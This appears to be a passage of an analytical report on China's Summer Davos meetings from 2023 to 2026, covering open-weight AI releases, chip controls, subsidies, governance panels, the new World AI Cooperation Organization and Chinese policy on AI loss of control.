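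So far the Chinese companies have kept publishing their models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and three days later Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Tunguz expected a flurry of open releases in the following weeks. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro in October and promised to release the weights under an open licence on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* called the model "open-weight" from the start. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, objected that the label described only "an intention" until the weights came out.

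Moonshot kept its promise after only 12 days, but during that time it controlled all access to the model. A company that needed more revenue could extend that delay to six months without announcing that it had given up on open source. The length of the delay is therefore a better early warning that a company is abandoning open source than anything it says about its principles.

Beijing has its own reasons to encourage publication. Xi restated China's commitment to open-source AI in July 2026, and a CGTN commentary published during the Dalian meeting called this commitment "not a concession" but an investment. That is more reassuring than a promise of generosity, because it implies that China expects to gain. A laboratory that is behind can win users by giving its model away, but these gains may shrink if it takes the lead, because it would then be giving away its advantage. The commitment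 will be tested hardest when a Chinese company has a model better than any closed American one and must decide whether to publish it.

### What chip controls have done

On a panel in Dalian, Adam Tooze, an economic historian at Columbia University, distinguished AI from China's other advanced exports. He saw solar panels and batteries as a clear gain for the world, especially for Africans without electricity. He said AI was "profoundly ambiguous in its impact" and raised national security questions, so no one should be surprised that countries fight over it.

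The American and Chinese governments view Unitree very differently. A year after Wang spoke in Tianjin, the Pentagon added the company to its list of Chinese firms linked to the military, which shuts it out of American defence contracts. Chan reported that Li praised Unitree in his keynote the same month. The listing doesn't show what, if anything, the company has supplied to China's armed forces. In his published reply to such restrictions, Li said only that some Chinese firms had faced "unfair external suppression" and had persevered.

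K3.1 Pro, like DeepSeek's model before it, shows that the controls haven't stopped Chinese progress. In Davos, Yutong Zhang said that Chinese companies achieved comparable performance with 1% of the resources of frontier laboratories. That is a company's own claim and sounds too good to be true, but even a weaker version would support both sides, because a shortage of chips may have forced engineers to be efficient, and the same engineers might have got further with more chips. Speakers in Dalian also mentioned money as a limit. Carlson Tong, who chairs Hong Kong's stock exchange and so has an obvious interest in the matter, said that China had the right conditions for innovation and "what it needs is capital flow", according to *Day 2 at Summer Davos 2026* (Letzing, Markovitz and colleagues, 2026).

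Chip controls may even have encouraged the openness that Li celebrates. A laboratory without enough chips to serve foreign customers can publish its model's weights so that other companies can run it on their own hardware. If Chinese developers disclosed the number and type of chips they used for each model, outsiders could compare their progress before and after each change in the American rules. The security argument is harder to test because it depends on military uses that neither government is likely to describe in public.

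### Subsidies, market access and the "China shock"

Western officials complain that state support gives Chinese companies an unfair advantage in industries from AI to electric cars. In a June 2026 report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, said that huge subsidies, including China's, can distort world markets. A company with public money behind it can sell below cost until its unsubsidised rivals close. Customers get low prices for a while but may have fewer suppliers afterwards.

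Li said that China couldn't afford so many subsidies, and credited the success of its electric cars to advances in materials, batteries and communications. Yang agreed that the subsidies were "not that big" and said that the state mainly invested in infrastructure. Neither gave an amount. Li's argument about cost is weak, because he put China's economy at 140 trillion yuan. One per cent of that is 1.4 trillion yuan, or about $200 billion, which China could afford and which would be enough to move world prices in a few industries. His claim that subsidies aren't the main cause of China's success is more plausible, since fierce competition and a huge home market surely matter too.

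Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a subsidy. Cash grants are easy to identify, but governments can also help companies with cheap loans, land or electricity. Aparna Bharadwaj of Boston Consulting Group said in the podcast with Yang that innovation in China relies on venture capital that the government often funds. Such an investment is a subsidy if the state accepts worse terms than a private investor would. A useful estimate would count all these forms of help in each industry and apply the same method to the United States and Europe. For AI, it would also have to show what share of each model's training cost was paid with public money.

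On market access, Li promised that China would "fully enforce national treatment for foreign enterprises", meaning that they would face the same rules as Chinese ones. The word "fully" suggests that officials don't always do so now. Access to AI is lopsided, since Americans and Europeans can download Chinese models freely while China blocks ChatGPT. Beijing isn't solely responsible for ChatGPT's absence, because OpenAI doesn't offer the service there either. Li's promise would look much stronger if an American company won approval to run a chatbot for the Chinese public on the same terms as a domestic rival. Chinese newcomers face obstacles too. Feng Xingya, chairman of the carmaker GAC, said in Dalian that the industry's long, complete supply chain makes it hard for new companies to grow.

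Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, said on the panel with Tooze that China can now make almost anything cheaply and in vast quantities. If Chinese households don't buy enough of it, she argued, the rest goes abroad and becomes a "China shock", but more household buying can turn that shock into a "China opportunity". Her argument can be checked against household spending and the trade surplus over several years. Ang thought Beijing would have to shift some of its attention from scientific breakthroughs to kinds of innovation that employ many people, as online shopping did.

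Her test is less informative about poorer countries, which Li presented as the main winners from open technology. Robin Pomeroy, who hosted the podcast with Yang and Bharadwaj, asked whether automation would let China keep the basic manufacturing that countries in Africa and South-East Asia had hoped to take over. Bharadwaj replied that large developing economies would increasingly tell Chinese companies to build factories and create jobs locally if they wanted to sell there. A free AI model may help a local business, but it won't make up for the manufacturing jobs a country misses out on if the factories stay in China.

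## Whether the meeting affects how AI is governed

Summer Davos has no procedure for agreeing on rules, so it could affect how AI is governed only indirectly, if people use ideas and contacts from it elsewhere or if the Chinese government announces policies there first. There is little public evidence of either since 2023. China has made its formal proposals on AI at other events, mostly at the World AI Conference in Shanghai a few weeks later.

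### What speakers have said about rules

The Forum held two panels on generative AI at the 2023 meeting, seven months after ChatGPT launched. At one, "Generative AI: Friend or Foe?", Pascale Fung, a computer scientist from Hong Kong, said "we must develop more guardrails", according to the World Economic Forum's *Asia's Generative AI Experts Call for Guardrails and Responsible Design* (2023). She thought that having a person check a model's output wasn't enough, and that developers also had to understand how their models work and align them with what people want, from the choice of training data to the model's performance on each task.

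Zhang Ya-Qin, who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned on the same panel that code written by AI could have results people couldn't control. He also wanted to keep AI away from critical decisions and sensitive data. A month earlier he had signed a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

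The second panel discussed who should write the rules. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, said governments "can't regulate what we don't know" and needed companies as partners (Pomeroy and Torkington, 2023, *How do we keep up with the pace of AI development?*). Slovenia's digital minister, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, wanted to take time before legislating, because a hasty law might miss the real risks or block useful inventions.

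The Forum ran the first panel through its new AI Governance Alliance, which brings together companies, governments, academics and civil society groups. The Alliance built on the Presidio Recommendations, voluntary guidelines from an earlier Forum summit. The Alliance is the clearest link between the Forum and AI governance, but it can only give advice, which companies are free to ignore.

In 2024 Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, said that AI was advancing much faster than the rules for it. He called on China and the United States to cooperate more on safe development (Fan and Zhang, 2024, *Generative AI safety prioritized*). Xue has chaired an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, so his views may have more influence in Beijing than those of most panellists.

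The later meetings paid more attention to putting AI to use. The World Economic Forum (2025) summarized the first day's AI discussion in Tianjin as being about how adoption was changing industries and jobs. In Dalian a year later, policymakers and executives mainly asked how to move technology out of the laboratory, according to Yan's *Innovation beyond labs takes center stage at Summer Davos* (2026).

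Xue spoke again in 2026, on a panel about why AI wasn't doing more for company profits. Feingold and colleagues reported that he grouped regulation with data centres and energy as infrastructure that was developing much more slowly than the most advanced models. Economic Daily (2026), a state newspaper, quoted him comparing the task to building roads, then petrol stations, then writing traffic rules. He wanted the state to improve its regulations, industries to police themselves and companies to accept responsibility. He also said the rapid spread of AI agents in China was creating new work for regulators.

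Another panellist, Roli Agrawal, compared governance to the brakes that let a driver go fast without fear of crashing, much as Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had done in Davos in 2025. But she was talking about controls inside a company, and advised firms to spend three dollars on architecture and governance for every dollar they put into AI itself. A company can follow that advice and still use a model whose developer never tested it for dangerous abilities.

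By 2026, speakers mostly presented rules as a way to help AI spread. The Forum quoted Zhang Ya-Qin, who was also in Dalian, on the shortage of training data for robots and the strengths of China's innovation system. He may well have raised safety again, but the Forum didn't mention it in its accounts.

### How the premier's words reach the public

The opening plenary on 24 June 2026 was due to end at 10:45. At 10:57 Xinhua published *China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026), whose only news was Li's promise to take part in AI governance. At 13:23 it published a longer version under the same headline, adding his warning about losing control. Short items like the first give editors a simple message to print before anyone has had time to study the speech.

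Foreign reporters were more interested in Li's warning about AI, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos* opened with it. A summary by the Forum's own staff, Letzing and colleagues, quoted Li on openness and cooperation and mentioned China's rocket launches and growing AI sector, but left out the warning. The government's full text contains the whole argument, and the Forum's video is a useful check on it because Li's spoken remarks sometimes differ.

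The day before the keynote, the state media outlet CGTN also published a commentary by Lin (2026) that contrasted American companies' closed models with a Chinese "commons" open to everyone. Lin wanted developing countries to help write the rules for AI, but he also argued that people should set no upper limit on AI's abilities and should let human values constrain only how it operates. That is hard to reconcile with Li's warning the next day, since a system's abilities might themselves make it dangerous. CGTN labels the article as the author's own opinion, so it is weak evidence of government policy.

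After the speech, some Chinese reports made Li's position sound like the general view of the meeting. Economic Daily repeated his warning almost word for word as fact, without naming him, and then said that participants considered good governance important for AI's wider use. China News Service (2026) reported that guests had high hopes for China's role in global governance. The guests it quoted praised Chinese industry and its ability to turn research into products, but none discussed international rules for AI.

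Li probably didn't take audience questions in 2026. The plenary lasted 45 minutes, the Forum's president and the provincial governor also appeared on stage, and the Forum's summary mentions no questions. Journalists therefore had no obvious chance to ask Li in public what he meant by losing control, or which Chinese body would prevent it. Executives can speak to him at the separate business symposium, but official reports of those exchanges lack the detail to show whether anyone raised AI safety.

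### The keynotes and China's formal proposals

Only the 2024 keynote contains clear hints of the AI policy that followed, which suggests that Beijing does not regularly use the speech to preview its AI policy.

| Keynote | Next formal step | Days later | Hint in the keynote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2023 | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October | 113 | None |
| 25 June 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building, 1 July | 6 | Li mentions the AI divide |
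| 25 June 2024 | Shanghai Declaration on AI governance, 4 July | 9 | Li calls for coordinated governance |
| 25 June 2025 | Li proposes a world AI cooperation organisation, 26 July | 31 | None |
| 24 June 2026 | 29 countries sign the organisation's founding agreement, 16 July | 22 | Li promises to take part in governance but names no organisation |

The principles in the 2023 initiative include respect for each country's sovereignty over AI and a leading role for the United Nations. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly asked governments to help poorer countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI, in a nonbinding resolution that China proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The resolution is consistent with Li's remarks about the AI divide six days earlier, but diplomats had already spent months negotiating the text, so he was describing a policy that was nearly finished.

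The 2025 speeches are the strongest evidence against the idea of a preview. Li said nothing about AI governance at Summer Davos in Tianjin. *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (Wang and Gong, 2025) reports that a month later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he proposed the new organisation and said that AI must remain a tool under human control. The conference also issued an action plan for global AI governance. Li could have announced all this at Summer Davos, but the Chinese government chose to wait for the Shanghai conference.

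On 17 June 2026 the government presented a white paper on global governance, and Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that China was inviting other countries to join. Li didn't mention the organisation in his keynote a week later.

The gaps in the table are therefore short mostly because of when the two events are held. Summer Davos takes place in late June and the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, so anything the Chinese government announces at the conference will follow Li's keynote within weeks, whatever he said in it.

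### The World AI Cooperation Organization so far

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement founding the intergovernmental AI cooperation organisation for China on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day, Xi Jinping presented the organisation to the World AI Conference as an answer to the call of the "Global South" (developing countries). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The conference also produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

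SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that tracks Chinese technical standards, describes how WAICO is meant to work. A council of member states will make decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. WAICO's main tasks are to train people and share technology, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. The agreement also mentions reducing risks, but none of the main tasks involves inspecting advanced models or delaying their release.

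SESEC listed 37 members of the organisation: 16 in its Asian group (which includes Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. No major Western democracy had joined. Most members have limited AI industries, and SESEC thinks they could end up adopting Chinese standards. In Asia Society's report on the Shanghai conference, Alvin Wang Graylin accepts that China probably wants to set standards before the UN does, but notes that the organisation's practical work closely resembles what the UN is proposing. Xi's offer of 5,000 training places over five years would be useful to members whatever Beijing's motive.

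China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that 38 countries were founding members and that China was the first to ratify (Yicai, 2026). He spoke of advancing the preparations and getting the organisation running, so it evidently wasn't operating yet.

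Summer Davos doesn't seem to have been an important place to recruit members. Of the six countries whose heads of government visited Dalian in June, only Kazakhstan is on SESEC's list. Rwanda isn't on it either, although Ingabire spoke at the meetings in 2023 and 2025. Some of these governments may join later, but the premier's attention in Dalian didn't persuade them to join within three weeks.

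### A preview of policy or an economic stage

The best argument for the meeting's influence is that useful political contact often happens in private. Graham Allison, a Harvard professor who regularly talks to foreign policy officials in Washington and Beijing, was in Dalian in 2026, as were Chinese officials, American academics and executives from both countries. Akshay Joshi, the Forum's head of cybersecurity, said afterwards on a World Economic Forum podcast that these conversations "can only happen under this roof". Someone like Xue Lan can hear a foreign concern at a panel or dinner and later pass it on to officials in Beijing, with no public record of where it came from.

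That is plausible, but Joshi works for the organiser, and such people can also meet outside Dalian. The American and Chinese presidents held a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and Asia Society expected AI governance to come up at another in September. The UN held a meeting on AI governance for all its members in Geneva in early July. A government that wants to negotiate over AI has better places to do it, where officials have the authority to make commitments.

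The public programme looks much more like an economic event. *Geopolitics and AI in Spotlight at China's 'Summer Davos'* (2026), an AFP report published by Asharq Al-Awsat, described the keynote as a chance for Li to address influential business leaders about China's economy. The developers of China's best-known open-weight models, who would have to follow any rules on advanced AI, were also largely missing from the reported panels, where they could have discussed such rules in public.

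Participants can voice some criticism, but little of it concerns AI policy. Presenters from Chinese state television moderated at least three panels in 2026. One was about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and ended with panellists describing it in words such as "innovation" and "resilience". Yet a Financial Times editor chaired a session on China's currency, and Adam Tooze said openly that AI raised national security questions. The Forum's accounts of the first two days contain no quotes criticising China's own AI regulations or its censorship of chatbots. Guests who need Chinese permits or customers have a reason to avoid the subject.

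The economic reading fits the evidence better. There would be good reason to reconsider if a negotiator, in a memoir or interview, traced an AI proposal to a conversation in Tianjin or Dalian, or if a Chinese official used a keynote to announce a new rule that no other official had mentioned. For now, the meeting most likely makes a modest contribution by letting foreign companies hear which official phrases are current and putting the premier on record in front of them.

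### Loss of control in Chinese rules and laboratories

Li's 2026 warning would matter more if Chinese developers had to act on it. China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to register many public chatbots and assess their security, but they concentrate on illegal, harmful or politically sensitive content. They also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, although a developer could lose control of an advanced system while still using it internally.

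Chinese guidance goes further than the binding rules. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of control among the dangers and recommends ways to prevent it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments that cover testing. A company that ignores either document faces no clear penalty.

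In Asia Society's report, Graylin found that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation and seldom as a research priority of their own. They follow the government's rules and already consider them a burden. Losing control of AI was largely absent from their priorities, and regulators also concentrate on controlling information. Several people told him that American chip controls make matters worse, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to skimp on testing. That may be true, but the argument also serves companies that want more chips.

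Paul Triolo, writing in the same report, is more optimistic. He describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that study advanced AI risks, and says it is a mistake to look for a single safety institute like Britain's. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models and AI agents, and researchers in Beijing are working on catastrophic risks and international standards. One leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's July remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo thinks the remarks showed that foreigners should take this community seriously.

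The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin mostly describes companies and regulators while Triolo describes researchers. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

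A rule that gave an independent tester access to unreleased models and let regulators delay a release because of the results would be strong evidence that officials are acting on Li's warning. Five days after his speech, the cabinet called for better testing and certification, which could lead to such a rule. Graylin, however, expects foreign proposals about loss of control to make little progress with Chinese regulators. He thinks the regulators would be more receptive to cooperation against criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological and chemical weapons. He also found support in Shanghai for an international safety-testing standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

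Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI, according to Asia Society. Such controls could keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, but they could also protect a Chinese lead. A useful clue to the motive would be whether the government restricts models that fail safety tests or all models above a certain level of ability.
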